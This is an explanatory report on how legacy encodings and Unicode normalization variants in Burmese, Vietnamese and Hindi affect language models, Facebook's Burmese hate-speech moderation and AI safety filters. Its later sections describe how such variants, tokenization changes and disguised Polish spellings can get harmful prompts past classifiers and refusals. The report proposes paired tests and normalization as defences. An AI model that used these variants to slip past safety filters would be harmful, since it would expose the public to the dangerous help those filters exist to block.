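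In Chinese and Korean, encodings that made the text shorter generally gave better predictions. In Tamil and Georgian, the encoding made no significant difference, even though the longest Tamil encoding produced about eight times as many units as the shortest. Jang and colleagues attribute this to how much of a word each character represents. A Chinese character usually stands for a meaningful part of a word and a Korean one for a whole syllable, while a Tamil character is a single consonant or vowel.

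Burmese and Hindi resemble Tamil in this respect, so a model trained only on Zawgyi might learn Burmese about as well as one trained only on standard Unicode. Nobody seems to have tried it, and unlike the encodings in the study, Zawgyi has the drawback of letting writers store the same word in many ways. Jang and colleagues didn't directly test Tamil's own legacy encoding, TSCII, either. They treated it as equivalent to using one unit per character.

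The best Korean model used an encoding that splits every syllable into exactly three parts, with a filler where a syllable has no final consonant. NFD also splits Korean syllables, but it uses no filler, so some syllables have two parts and others have three. An encoding that split syllables this way did no better than its length would predict, so the best model's result doesn't support using NFD.

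No model in the study had to handle two encodings of the same language. A Tamil model that performs equally well whichever encoding it is trained on may still fail on text in another. Jang and colleagues note this limitation and expect that encodings could behave differently in a multilingual model.

### How to test a current model

Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to reveal a problem with variants, partly because researchers often remove the differences before scoring. *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction* (2026) tests how well models correct scanned text in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Before scoring, it converts every answer to NFC and deletes the zero width joiners and non-joiners, which some models insert where they don't belong. This is reasonable for a study of recognition errors, but it means a model could mix both encodings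 of ड़ without losing points.

A model can also appear to treat two variants alike because it is equally bad at both. The smallest XGLM model lost no accuracy when Altıntaş and colleagues tested it on text with added marks, but it had answered only 25% of the unchanged Farsi questions correctly, no better than guessing. The same could easily happen in Burmese. In *BURMESE-SAN* (2026), a set of Burmese tests for language models, Mistral Small 3.1 scored between 0 and about 6 on each measure, while the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored between 13 and 79. Of these two models, only Gemma would give an informative comparison of Zawgyi with standard Burmese.

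The material for a proper test already exists. Htet and Dras produced 7,500 pairs of Burmese sentences, translated by people, for which a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A researcher could convert a copy of the pairs to Zawgyi and give a model both versions. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. Suppose the model gets 75% of the standard pairs right:

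- About 75% on the Zawgyi pairs would mean that it reads both encodings equally well.
- A score clearly between 75% and 33% would mean that it reads Zawgyi, but worse.
- About 33% would mean that it can't read Zawgyi well enough to do the task.

The researcher would need access to the model itself, or at least to know how text is processed before reaching it, since a service might convert Zawgyi first. Zawgyi allows many spellings of a word, so text from a converter may be more consistent than what people typed, and the score could be too high. The same method works for Vietnamese, with one copy of the questions in NFC and another in NFD.

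Until someone publishes such results, we can only say what seems likely. For Vietnamese, a model that applies NFC will do equally well on the NFC and NFD copies. A model without a normalizer can probably still handle NFD, because the plain letters remain in order with the marks between them. At worst, it could ignore the marks and treat the text like the unaccented Vietnamese that people often type in a hurry, leaving some words ambiguous. Hindi's dotted letters occur in relatively few words, so they should have little effect on a whole message.

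Performance on Zawgyi is the hardest to predict. A model may read it well if its training data included unconverted web pages from the 2010s, but may not if its developers converted or discarded all the Zawgyi. Even then, some of the text would be familiar, because most plain consonants have the same code points in Zawgyi and Unicode. The model might recognize enough words to identify a message's topic but still misunderstand what the writer said about it.

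## Facebook's moderation of Burmese

Facebook's moderation of Burmese is the one large, documented case in which competing encodings hampered a safety system. In 2018 Facebook's software had trouble finding hate speech in Burmese, and many people could not properly read the instructions for reporting it. Facebook then began converting Burmese text to Unicode before checking it. Facebook also had very few staff who could read Burmese, and for years it did little about warnings from people who knew Myanmar. These failures probably contributed more to the problem than the encodings did.

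### The failure in 2018

Many people in Myanmar used the internet almost entirely through Facebook. Phone companies let customers use it without paying for data, and by 2018 it had about 18 million active users in a country of some 50 million. Nationalist groups and the military used it to spread hatred of Muslims, especially the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. In August 2017, after Rohingya insurgents attacked police stations, the army began a crackdown that forced about 700,000 people to flee. In March 2018, a UN investigator said that people had used Facebook to incite violence against the Rohingya.

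In *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), Reuters identified more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims that were still on Facebook that August. Almost all were in Burmese, and some had been online for six years. They called Muslims dogs and maggots or urged people to shoot them, both of which Facebook's rules already prohibited.

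Facebook relied heavily on users to report such posts, partly because its software struggled with Burmese text. A company official told Reuters that slurs were hard to identify because of the way computers often rendered Burmese fonts. The official was probably describing the Zawgyi problem loosely, since classifiers process code points rather than what appears on the screen.

More than 90% of phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi at the time. Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, gave the company's view that the lack of a single standard made bad content harder to detect automatically and harder for users to report, could weaken account security, and meant less support for Myanmar's other languages.

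### Reporting tools that people couldn't read

At first, Facebook's menus and reporting forms were only in English, which most people in Myanmar don't speak. The company later added a Burmese version with the help of volunteer translators. But a Zawgyi phone could not properly display instructions in standard Unicode, such as those in Facebook's Help Center.

Facebook had also offered its menus in Zawgyi. In 2018 it removed that option for new users and worked on font converters for existing ones, so that everyone would eventually see the same buttons and instructions. In the short term, new users whose phones had only a Zawgyi font may have been worse off, because the Burmese menus were now in Unicode, which their phones couldn't display properly.

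According to Facebook, people seldom reported hate speech or misinformation in Burmese. It blamed problems with the reporting tools, problems displaying fonts, and users' unfamiliarity with its rules. Only the font problem clearly comes from the encoding, and Facebook published no reporting rates that would show how much each cause mattered.

Reporting often failed even for people who could use the forms. In 2014, activists complained about a post that showed a photograph of an aid worker and called him a traitor to the nation. Facebook replied that the photograph didn't break its rules. After six weeks of further complaints, an employee explained that the activists had reported the photograph and not the comment above it. The UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar later used the standard form to report a post against a human rights defender and found the response slow and ineffective. Users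 shared or reposted that post more than 1,000 times. The activists and the UN mission probably had no trouble with fonts.

### From 13% to 52%

In August 2018, Facebook announced that it had "proactively identified" about 52% of the content it removed for hate speech in Myanmar in the second quarter of that year, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. For the third quarter of 2018, Warofka gave a figure of 63% of the roughly 64,000 items the company acted on. Facebook therefore found about 40,000 of those items itself, and users presumably reported the other 24,000.

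These percentages are shares of the hate speech Facebook removed, not of all the hate speech in Myanmar. Suppose people post 10,000 hateful messages in a quarter and Facebook removes 1,000, of which it found 520 itself and users reported 480. The proactive share is 52%, but Facebook has found only about 5% of the hateful messages itself. If users then lose patience with the forms and their reports lead to only 100 removals, the share rises to 84% with no improvement in detection. Facebook gave no totals for the two earlier quarters, so it isn't possible to rule out this effect.

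Some of the proactive detection may also have been done by people, since Facebook credited the increase to investment in both technology and people. That spring, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said in an interview that Facebook's systems detected inflammatory messages in Myanmar the previous September. Six Myanmar organisations disputed who had detected them, writing, "We believe your system, in this case, was us," and Zuckerberg apologised.

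Converting Zawgyi to Unicode probably had little to do with the rise to 52%, because most of the rise seems to have come before Facebook began converting all content for classification. Facebook wrote in 2019 that it had begun doing this "about a year ago". By its account, the work followed the withdrawal of the Zawgyi menus, which was still under way in August 2018, and the second quarter had ended in June. Conversion may have contributed to the 63% in the third quarter, but Facebook didn't say so. Facebook also had an older converter based on handwritten rules, but it hasn't said whether the classifiers used it.

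Facebook could have improved detection without converting Zawgyi to Unicode, because a classifier can learn from Zawgyi directly. Zawgyi was on more than 90% of phones, so most of the Burmese posts available for training were probably in that encoding. A classifier trained on them would have been weaker on Unicode posts and unusual Zawgyi spellings, but it could still have found many common insults.

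Mistaken removals also seem to have increased. Victoire Rio, who led the Myanmar Tech Accountability Network, told Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon in *On social media, cleaning up isn't easy* that moderation errors had visibly increased in the third quarter of 2018. The proactive share reached 63% in the same quarter. In October, Facebook blocked the page of a news outlet, the Myanmar Pressphoto Agency, for nearly ten hours after it posted pictures of a rally with the anti-Muslim monk Wirathu. The outlet's founder believed that the software had recognised the monk's face and the banners of the army's commander, in which case the encoding of the captions played no part.

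### Converting all text before classification

Facebook's repair had two parts, one for the classifiers and one for readers. For the classifiers, the process was:

1. Facebook's retrained version of Google's detector estimates whether a text is in Zawgyi or Unicode.
2. If the text is in Zawgyi, a converter changes it to standard Unicode.
3. The classifiers for hate speech and other banned content receive the Unicode version.

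The classifiers then need to learn only one encoding, and examples originally typed in Zawgyi can help them recognise the same insults in Unicode posts.

Facebook also expected that human reviewers would no longer need to know which encoding a reported post used. Previously, a reviewer whose computer had the wrong font for a post presumably saw garbled text, which would have slowed the review.

Showing text to readers also requires identifying which font their phone uses. After the width test described earlier, the app includes the result in the language code it sends with each request, for example my_Qaag_MM. The server then converts any text that doesn't match the phone's encoding before sending it.

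Facebook announced in 2019 that this conversion was fully in place on Facebook and Messenger. Besides the detector's weakness on short texts, the company described three remaining difficulties:

- **Many kinds of text.** People had typed Zawgyi into posts, comments, user names, video subtitles and private messages. Facebook had no single pipeline through which all of these passed, so engineers had to add conversion in many places and could miss one.
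- **Cost.** Running the detector and converter every time someone opened any kind of content would have taken too much time and computing power.
- **Notifications.** The server sends these without a request from the phone, so the app has no chance to check the font first.

Short comments matter most for safety, since an insult or a threat may be only two or three words long. Conversion errors are also harder to notice before classification than in display. A reader who sees a garbled post can complain, but a classifier scores a garbled comment as usual, and a low score looks the same as one for a harmless comment.

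Facebook called Google's library a major upgrade over its older rules but did not publish how much hate speech its classifiers found with and without conversion. That comparison would be the best evidence of how much harm the encoding did, and Facebook could have made it by running the same classifier on a sample of posts before and after conversion.

Even perfect conversion would not have covered all the hate speech. The material Reuters collected included images and videos, and a text converter can't convert words in a picture.

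### How much the encoding explains

The shortage of people who could read Burmese began earlier and is easier to document. In 2014 Facebook had a single Burmese-speaking reviewer, a contractor in Dublin. Reuters and Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon give these later figures:

| Date | Reviewers who knew Burmese | Facebook users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 4 | 7.3 million | 1.8 million |
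| June 2018 | about 60 | 18 million | 300,000 |
| November 2018 | 99 | 20 million | 202,000 |

Rio put the global average at one reviewer for every 115,000 users. Facebook hired quickly but still had fewer reviewers per user in Myanmar than elsewhere, despite the recent violence.

Conversion could not make up for this shortage, because Facebook used its software mainly to pick out posts for people to check, and those people still had to understand them. In its early years, an outsourced team in Manila handled posts from Myanmar but had no Burmese speakers. A former member recalled that when reviewers didn't understand the language of a possible hate post, they said so and left the post to Facebook. After riots in 2014, the Myanmar government also began sending complaints to Facebook. Chris Tun, a consultant who helped arrange this, said the government's side had to translate the posts into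 English first.

Translation software was little help. Reuters found a post that called for killing every *kalar* in Myanmar, a word that once meant a foreigner and is now often a slur for people of South Asian descent. Facebook translated the post into English as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Reuters didn't report the post's encoding, so the mistake could have come from garbled text or from a shortage of translated Burmese text for training. Facebook also said that it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the example doesn't show whether that system flagged the post.

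The same slur provides some evidence that Facebook's software could sometimes detect Burmese words despite the competing encodings. In 2017, before the new conversion, Facebook's algorithms took down every mention of *kalar* in Burmese and English, including harmless uses, according to the founder of the Myanmar Pressphoto Agency. "Every mention" must be an exaggeration, since Reuters found many posts with the word still online a year later. But if the account is broadly right, the software could find the Burmese word in at least some encodings and could not tell an insult from an ordinary use. Converting the text would help the software find the word but not judge how a writer used it.

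Facebook also had several years of warning. The filmmaker Aela Callan met a Facebook vice president in November 2013 to raise the problem. The researcher Matt Schissler gave staff specific examples of hate speech and false rumours in 2014, then spoke at the company's headquarters in March 2015. David Madden, who had founded a technology centre in Yangon, spoke there two months later. Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had been too slow to respond. Former reviewers said the company had trained them to leave posts up when in doubt, and that they sometimes had only a few seconds to decide.

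Zawgyi was a known problem that Facebook could have tackled earlier. It had been the usual way to write Burmese online for years when the company set up a dedicated Myanmar team in 2018. With that team and Google's free library, Facebook had conversion working for its classifiers within about a year. The delay was therefore partly a decision about priorities, although Facebook did not cause the original split between Zawgyi and Unicode.

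Outside assessments generally treat the encoding as one problem among several. The best known is *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) by BSR, a non-profit consultancy, which Facebook paid for but BSR controlled. BSR spoke to around 60 people and organisations affected by or involved with the issue, and found wide agreement that Facebook needed Burmese staff who understood the country's politics, religions and languages. BSR expected the move to Unicode to make reporting easier and to help against hate speech, but it listed this recommendation under broader changes in Myanmar, along with legal reform and digital education, rather than under the enforcement of Facebook's rules. Some interviewees doubted that software could handle Burmese script at all, or that there was enough translated text to train it.

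Facebook paid for BSR's assessment, which may have made the findings gentler. The international law blog Opinio Juris called the assessment anodyne in the title of *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), and argued that its findings fell short of the admission of fault that news outlets had described. But the criticism of Facebook's staffing doesn't depend on BSR's assessment. In *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence*, Rio blames the company for its minimal ability to detect Burmese hate speech automatically and for investing too little in human moderators.

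Local organisations came to a similar view. *Hate Speech Ignited* (2020), by Burma Monitor, Progressive Voice and 17 other groups, lists four difficulties in controlling hate speech on Facebook. One is the mismatch between the codes in a text and what appears on the screen. The others are that people repost what Facebook removes, moderators may lack context or be prejudiced, and hate speech moves to channels that are harder to monitor. The groups held their main discussions in January and December 2019, so some of what they described may predate the full conversion.

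Myanmar's military also ran fake accounts and popular pages about celebrities, beauty and entertainment to spread its messages. In the second half of 2018, Facebook removed 490 pages and 163 accounts, many of them for hiding their links to the military. Investigators can detect an operation like this without a classifier that understands Burmese, for example by noticing that several accounts post the same comment at regular intervals.

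Twitter is a rough comparison, because some of the anti-Rohingya posts there were in English and so had no Zawgyi problem. Hundreds of new accounts appeared after the insurgents' attacks in August 2017, and a year later Reuters could still find tweets calling the Rohingya illegal immigrants and terrorists. Such posts could therefore stay online for a year even in a language that Twitter's staff could read. This is weak evidence about Facebook, because Twitter had different rules and far fewer users in Myanmar.

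All this suggests that Zawgyi made a badly understaffed system worse but did not cause the failure alone. Its share can't be quantified, partly because the causes reinforced one another. With so few reviewers, Facebook depended more on its software and on users' reports, and the encoding impaired both. Outsiders also lacked the data to separate the causes. Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) notes the UN mission's regret that Facebook would not provide figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar.

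### Moderation in 2025 and 2026

The most recent evidence comes from Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026). From August 2025 to July 2026, the group looked for public posts serious enough that international human rights law would allow or require restrictions on them. It found 232 on Facebook, more than half aimed at the Rohingya. It watched each post for a month, reported those still online and appealed when Facebook rejected a report.

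| Stage | Posts that disappeared | Posts still online |
|---|---|---|
| One month without action by the group | 132 | 100 |
| After the group's reports | 3 | 97 |
| After its appeals | 13 | 84 |

One chart in the study gives a total of 140 deletions after the reports, but its other figures add up to 135.

The 132 early disappearances don't measure Facebook's automatic detection. Facebook shows the same notice whenever a post becomes unavailable, so the group couldn't tell whether the software had found a post, another user had reported it or its author had deleted it. The sample isn't representative either. The group found posts through keyword searches, Facebook's recommendations and tips from other organisations, and left out the most dangerous ones because it reported those immediately.

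The reports and appeals give a clearer result because Human Rights Myanmar knew exactly what it had submitted. Facebook accepted 3 of 100 reports, rejected 89 and never answered 8. Many of the rejections came exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report, and Facebook answered most of the rejected appeals after exactly 156 hours. The group suggests that Facebook may have closed some cases automatically when they reached a deadline, though it could not confirm this. If so, neither the text of those posts nor its encoding affected the decisions.

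Facebook's policy also changed in January 2025, when Zuckerberg announced that the company would do less proactive enforcement in order to make fewer mistakes. Worldwide removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. The share that Facebook found before users reported it fell from 95% to somewhere between 66% and 74%. Facebook doesn't publish separate figures for Myanmar, so the effect there is unknown.

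The hate speech in the sample would be hard for software to judge in any encoding. Three-quarters of the posts contained slurs or mocked people's identity, and 61% accused a whole group of being criminals or a threat. Only 1% called for immediate violence, partly because the sample excluded the worst posts. Many posts depended on false stories or the history of the conflict, which a classifier may miss even if it recognises every word.

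Human Rights Myanmar never mentions Zawgyi, Unicode or encodings, so its results are not evidence that the old problem continues. Facebook reportedly stopped converting posts for readers in July 2025, just before the monitoring began, but that report was about what people saw on their screens. It is not publicly known whether Facebook still converts text before it reaches the classifiers. If it has stopped, any remaining Zawgyi posts could again be harder for the classifiers to recognise.

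If the group kept the original text of the posts, it could check this by running an encoding detector on all 232 and comparing how many Zawgyi and Unicode posts disappeared in the first month. The result might be inconclusive because the sample may contain only a handful of Zawgyi posts. Most people in Myanmar have probably moved to Unicode, and a keyword search typed in Unicode may have missed other Zawgyi posts. A stronger test would use matched pairs of posts that differ only in encoding, but publishing new hate speech to test Facebook would be unethical. Researchers can run this test more safely on classifiers they run themselves.

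## Whether safety classifiers and refusals carry over between variants

No one seems to have published a test of a language model or safety classifier on the same harmful prompts in Zawgyi and standard Unicode, or in NFC and NFD. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary Burmese and Vietnamese prompts, Bangla in different scripts, and disguised words in Polish. This evidence makes it likely that safeguards sometimes fail to carry over between variants, but it doesn't show how often. Such a failure does little harm if the model can't understand the request, so the most dangerous variants are those that the model can read but its filter can't.

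### How each safeguard can fail

A word-list filter compares code points, so it either finds a word or misses it completely. An entry in standard Unicode matches a Zawgyi post only if every character in the word has the same code point in both encodings, as most plain consonants do. Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues (2022) note in *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* that Burmese has no fixed rule for putting spaces between words. A filter therefore has to search for each entry anywhere in the text, and a short slur can turn up by accident inside a harmless phrase. They also cite earlier research in which keyword lists performed poorly at detecting hate speech.

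A classifier fails more gradually. It calculates a score, usually between 0 and 1, from the tokens and flags the text if the score is above a threshold. Unfamiliar tokens can raise or lower the score. When a threat is written in decomposed Vietnamese, the plain letters may be enough to keep its score high. In Zawgyi, the classifier might have to rely on plain consonants, names and any English words.

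Sometimes a classifier still scores harmful texts higher than harmless ones, but most of the scores are too low. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) found in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, that LlamaGuard 3 8B and ShieldGemma 9B worked best with a threshold of about 0.1 rather than the usual 0.5. A variant that lowered the scores only slightly could push more harmful prompts below a fixed threshold, even if the classifier partly recognized them.

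The training data may also be too small to cover two encodings. Nkemelu and colleagues collected 226 Burmese hate posts from Facebook before Myanmar's 2020 election. If half of them had been in Zawgyi, a classifier trained without conversion would have had only 113 examples in each encoding.

A refusal depends on the model recognizing that a request is harmful. Developers usually teach refusals after the main training and with far fewer examples, so a model could have learned to read Zawgyi from old web pages without seeing a single Zawgyi request in its refusal training. The refusal might still carry over if the model represents the Zawgyi and Unicode versions of a request similarly internally. Geh and colleagues got past refusals just by changing how requests were tokenized, which is evidence that refusals don't always carry over.

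### When the model can read more than its filter

If someone asks in Zawgyi how to make a poison, a model that reads Zawgyi badly may answer a different question, ask what the person meant or produce garbled Burmese. None of these responses gives the person dangerous information, but they lower the refusal rate, so a study that counted only refusals would record them as safety failures.

Something similar seems to happen with Bangla. *BanglaShield* (2026) tests prompts in the native script, in Latin letters and in a mixture of Bangla and English. Two models, Command A+ and TigerLLM, rarely complied with harmful requests in Latin letters, but they also scored only 25.2% and 32.8% on offensive prompts that were permitted, where the right response was a safe and useful answer. The study concludes that they had failed to understand the text rather than identified the harm. Romanized Bangla is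 not an encoding variant, but a model's failure to understand Zawgyi text could also be mistaken for safe behavior.

The risk is much greater when the model understands the request and only the filter fails. Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B gave safe responses to 85.4% of their prompts by itself and to 95.0% when LlamaGuard 3 8B blocked the prompts it classified as harmful. If a variant got past LlamaGuard but did not change Llama's responses, the share of unsafe responses would rise from 5% back to about 15%.

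A second filter that checks the model's answers may still catch the problem, because the model might answer a Zawgyi question in the standard Burmese encoding, which the filter can process. However, such filters often use the prompt as well, so they lose a useful clue when the prompt is unreadable. When Tasawong and colleagues hid the prompt from LlamaGuard 3 8B while it judged the answer, the share of cases in which it recognized a harmful prompt but mistook the harmful answer for a safe one rose from 16% to 26%.

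Developers could also ask the model to classify each prompt before answering, so that the filter can read everything the model can. In *BanglaShield* this reduced compliance with harmful requests by only about five percentage points in each written form, and the models still complied with about 30% of them. The choice of model mattered more, since Claude Haiku 4.5 without a filter complied less often with native-script and mixed prompts than every other model did with one. A filter that can read the same text as the model is therefore not enough if the model tends to comply with harmful requests.

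### Burmese and Vietnamese prompts

SEA-SafeguardBench covers Burmese, Vietnamese, five other Southeast Asian languages and English. Its general part has 600 prompts with responses in each language. Tasawong and colleagues took 200 from each of three English benchmarks, translated them with Google's software and asked native speakers to edit every translation. They started with machine translation because people translating from scratch produced different versions of the same sentence. For another part, native speakers wrote prompts about local subjects. A third part contains requests for content that might go against local customs, such as an article encouraging people to break a taboo.

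The team describes how it built and checked the dataset but mentions no step for detecting Zawgyi or normalizing text. The Burmese in the general part is almost certainly standard Unicode, because annotators edited the output of Google's translation software, which produces standard Unicode. For the same reason, the Vietnamese probably uses composed letters. The encoding of the prompts that people typed themselves is less certain, though a Zawgyi detector could check all but the shortest ones.

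Tasawong and colleagues report the false-positive rate, which is the share of safe prompts flagged by mistake, and F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. Each language has 349 harmful and 251 safe general prompts, so the share of harmful prompts caught can be calculated from these figures. The table lists that share first, then the false-positive rate.

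| Classifier | English | Vietnamese | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97%, 44% | 97%, 52% | 97%, 71% |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 79%, 12% | 74%, 12% | 57%, 11% |
| LlamaGuard 3 1B | 73%, 12% | 65%, 11% | 10%, 2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57%, 14% | 48%, 11% | 21%, 8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 54%, 5% | 41%, 3% | 0%, 0% |

All five did somewhat worse in Vietnamese than in English and much worse in Burmese. The four specialized classifiers flagged fewer Burmese prompts, both harmful and safe, and OpenAI's service flagged none. Lowering its threshold would not have helped, because it ranked harmful Burmese prompts above safe ones about as well as random scores would (58.3 versus about 58.2). It scored 85.6 on the same measure in Vietnamese.

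Gemma, a general-purpose model that the researchers instructed to act as a classifier, had the opposite problem. It caught as many harmful prompts in Burmese as in English but also flagged most of the safe ones. Its Burmese F1 of 78.3 was only 4.7 points above the 73.6 that a program would get by flagging every prompt.

An unfamiliar encoding could also make a classifier flag either more text or less. Some classifiers would be useless for comparing encodings, because one that flags nothing in Unicode Burmese would probably flag nothing in Zawgyi either.

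The benchmark also measures how often language models answer safely, but it gives only averages for the seven Southeast Asian languages. On the general prompts, Llama 3.1 70B answered safely 83.6% of the time in those languages and 90.9% in English. GPT-4.1 differed little, at 98.4% and 98.9%. LlamaGuard 3 8B judged these answers. By the same calculation as in the table, it caught about 73% of harmful English answers in the benchmark's own test but only about 44% of harmful Burmese ones, so some of the Burmese answers it accepted were probably harmful.

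### Hate speech in *BURMESE-SAN*

The toxicity task in *BURMESE-SAN* uses real Burmese social media text, with 200 clean examples and 200 containing hate speech. It keeps distorted spellings because people write this way, sometimes to avoid detection. For the sentiment task, which asks whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, *BURMESE-SAN* corrects typing errors and characters stored in the wrong order so that they don't affect the result.

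Both decisions make sense, but neither task can measure how much an unusual spelling matters, because that would require a corrected and an uncorrected copy of each text. The instructions for the benchmark's quality checkers also list Zawgyi as an encoding error to fix. The toxicity task used an existing dataset without adapting it, so it may still contain a few Zawgyi posts, but they have no separate scores.

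| Model | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.7 |
| GPT-5 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.8 |

The benchmark adjusts its scores for guessing. If a score of zero means no better than guessing, Gemini was right about 84% of the time and Llama about 63%. These numbers may be unreliable, because the results for Claude Sonnet 4 seem to be in the wrong columns and the toxicity scores of all the models follow their overall scores suspiciously closely.

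The other tasks show that a model can handle even standard Burmese much better than a filter does. GPT-4o scored 75.7 for answering questions about a Burmese passage, while OpenAI's moderation service caught none of the harmful Burmese prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench. A chatbot that combined the two would have had to rely almost entirely on the model's refusals. Language models have improved quickly in Burmese, so this gap could widen if filters improve more slowly.

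### Disguised words in Polish

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) ran the kind of comparison that is missing for encoding variants. Baszta is a small Polish classifier with 124 million parameters. It labels text separately for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The developers tested it on 520 prompts, nearly all requests for help with a crime, and then on the same prompts altered in six ways.

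They also wrote a cleanup program that runs before the classifier. It replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes with Latin letters, removes spaces between the letters of a word, shortens runs of repeated letters, and turns digits used as letters back into letters. The table shows how many of Baszta's labels differed from its labels for the original prompts.

| Alteration | Labels changed | Labels changed after cleanup |
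|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits or symbols for letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Spaces inside words | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several at once | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The program doesn't restore missing accents, so that row doesn't change. Baszta's macro F1, the average over its five categories, was 0.496 on the original prompts, 0.405 on the altered ones and 0.473 after cleanup. The label changes are probably the better guide, because some categories had so few examples that a few mistakes could noticeably change the F1 average.

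Each prompt gets five labels, so 8.7% means about 226 changed labels out of 2,600. These could belong to as few as 46 of the 520 prompts or as many as 226, which is between 9% and 43% of prompts.

Look-alike letters are the closest to an encoding variant, because a reader would see the same text. They changed 5.5% of the labels, even though Baszta's training included look-alikes. Cleanup restored the original letters exactly, so all the labels changed back. NFC would do the same for composed and decomposed Vietnamese.

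Zawgyi is harder to clean up, because its code points don't stand out in Burmese text the way a Cyrillic letter does in a Polish word. The Polish test also used alterations that someone might use to fool a filter, and Baszta was trained on three of the six. Górski and colleagues acknowledge that their cleanup program reverses changes they had made themselves, which makes the test partly circular. The 5.5% is therefore not an estimate for Zawgyi or NFD, and a classifier with no Zawgyi in its training could do much worse.

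Baszta also shows that a classifier can fail while still telling texts apart. The classifier was trained mostly on statements but tested on commands. It still ranked the prompts well, but its scores for the harmful ones fell sharply, and adjusting the scores recovered much of the loss. The developers had to include safe texts when setting the adjustment, because otherwise the classifier flagged every safe text as a crime. If Zawgyi lowered a classifier's scores in the same way, developers would need both harmful and harmless Zawgyi examples to correct them.

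### A paired test

A direct test would give a model each prompt twice, changing only the encoding. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) has a related aim for Bangla, which is to separate the danger of a request from its script, dialect and spelling. It also includes harmless prompts, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. A version for encoding variants could work like this:

1. Collect harmful prompts and give each one a harmless twin on the same subject. The part of SEA-SafeguardBench that native speakers wrote already has more than 200 such pairs in Burmese.
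2. Convert a second copy to the other form, as in the comprehension test suggested earlier. A native speaker can check the Zawgyi copy in a Zawgyi font.
3. Compare the token IDs. If the model's tokenizer applies NFC, the two Vietnamese copies will be identical, and any difference in the answers will be due to chance.
4. Send both copies with the same settings. Repeating each prompt is useful because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time.
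5. Ask native speakers to label each answer as a refusal, useful help with something harmful or a useless answer. They should not know which encoding the prompt was in. A classifier would be a poor judge here, since it might have the same weakness as the safeguards being tested.

Suppose a researcher does this with 200 harmful prompts and gets the following invented results:

| | Refused in the variant | Not refused in the variant |
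|---|---|---|
| **Refused in the standard form** | 150 | 20 |
| **Not refused in the standard form** | 4 | 26 |

The model refuses 170 prompts in the standard form (85%) and 154 in the variant (77%). For 176 prompts the encoding made no difference. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the other 24. If the encoding had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, so one would expect about 12 of each kind. The statistic measures how far the actual split is from that:

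`(20 − 4)² / (20 + 4) = 256 / 24 ≈ 10.7`

Chance alone would produce a statistic above 3.84 about 5% of the time and one of 10.7 or more about 0.1% of the time, so the encoding very probably affected refusals. The best estimate is a drop of 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 13. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would give a statistic of only about 4.2, because it ignores that the prompts were the same.

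A small number of disagreements would be much less informative. If the model refused six prompts only in the standard form and two only in the variant, the statistic would be 2.0. A difference that size could easily be due to chance, but it wouldn't show that the encodings are equally safe.

The harmless twins check whether the model understands the variant. If it answers 180 of them properly in the standard form and 176 in the variant, it evidently does, and most of the 20 lost refusals are probably real safety failures. If it answers only 60 in the variant, many of the 20 answers it gave instead of refusing are likely to be useless. The native speakers' labels can show which of those answers give useful help with the harmful request. If 15 do, the safety problem is serious, but if only one does, the main problem is that the model reads the variant badly. The twins would also show whether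 the model refuses harmless questions because their encoding is unusual.

The same prompts can test a classifier, using one McNemar's test for the harmful prompts it misses and another for the harmless ones it flags. Recording the scores as well as the labels would show whether the classifier can't distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in the variant at all or only scores them too low.

A researcher should also test the filter and the model together, because the risk to the public depends on how many harmful prompts get past the filter and then get useful help from the model. That number can't be calculated from separate failure rates, since it depends on how often the filter and the model fail on the same prompts. If each fails on 10% of the Zawgyi prompts, the combined system could fail on anywhere from 0% to 10% of them.

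## Where to normalize and convert, and what it costs

Repairs for encoding variants work best when software converts legacy text first, then applies NFC, then fixes the script's remaining look-alikes. Both the filter and the model should receive the result. NFC takes little computation and rarely does harm. Most of the risk comes from mistaking other text for Zawgyi and converting it, and from cleaning programs that delete marks or joiners a language needs.

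### The order of repairs

1. **Keep the original.** The system saves the message exactly as it arrived. It may need that copy to undo a wrong conversion, and anyone reviewing an appeal should see what the writer actually sent.
2. **Convert legacy text.** If the message contains characters in the Myanmar range, a detector estimates whether they are Zawgyi, and a converter rewrites any Zawgyi as standard Unicode. This has to come before normalization, which gives every code point its standard meaning.
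3. **Apply NFC.** The Unicode Consortium recommends that converters for legacy encodings produce NFC where possible, but not all of them do, so it is safer to apply it separately.
4. **Apply script-specific rules.** These replace the look-alikes that NFC leaves alone, such as the two-piece Hindi vowels. Because the text is already in NFC, the rules need only one entry for a letter like ệ instead of five. If a rule adds or moves marks, the program should apply NFC again.
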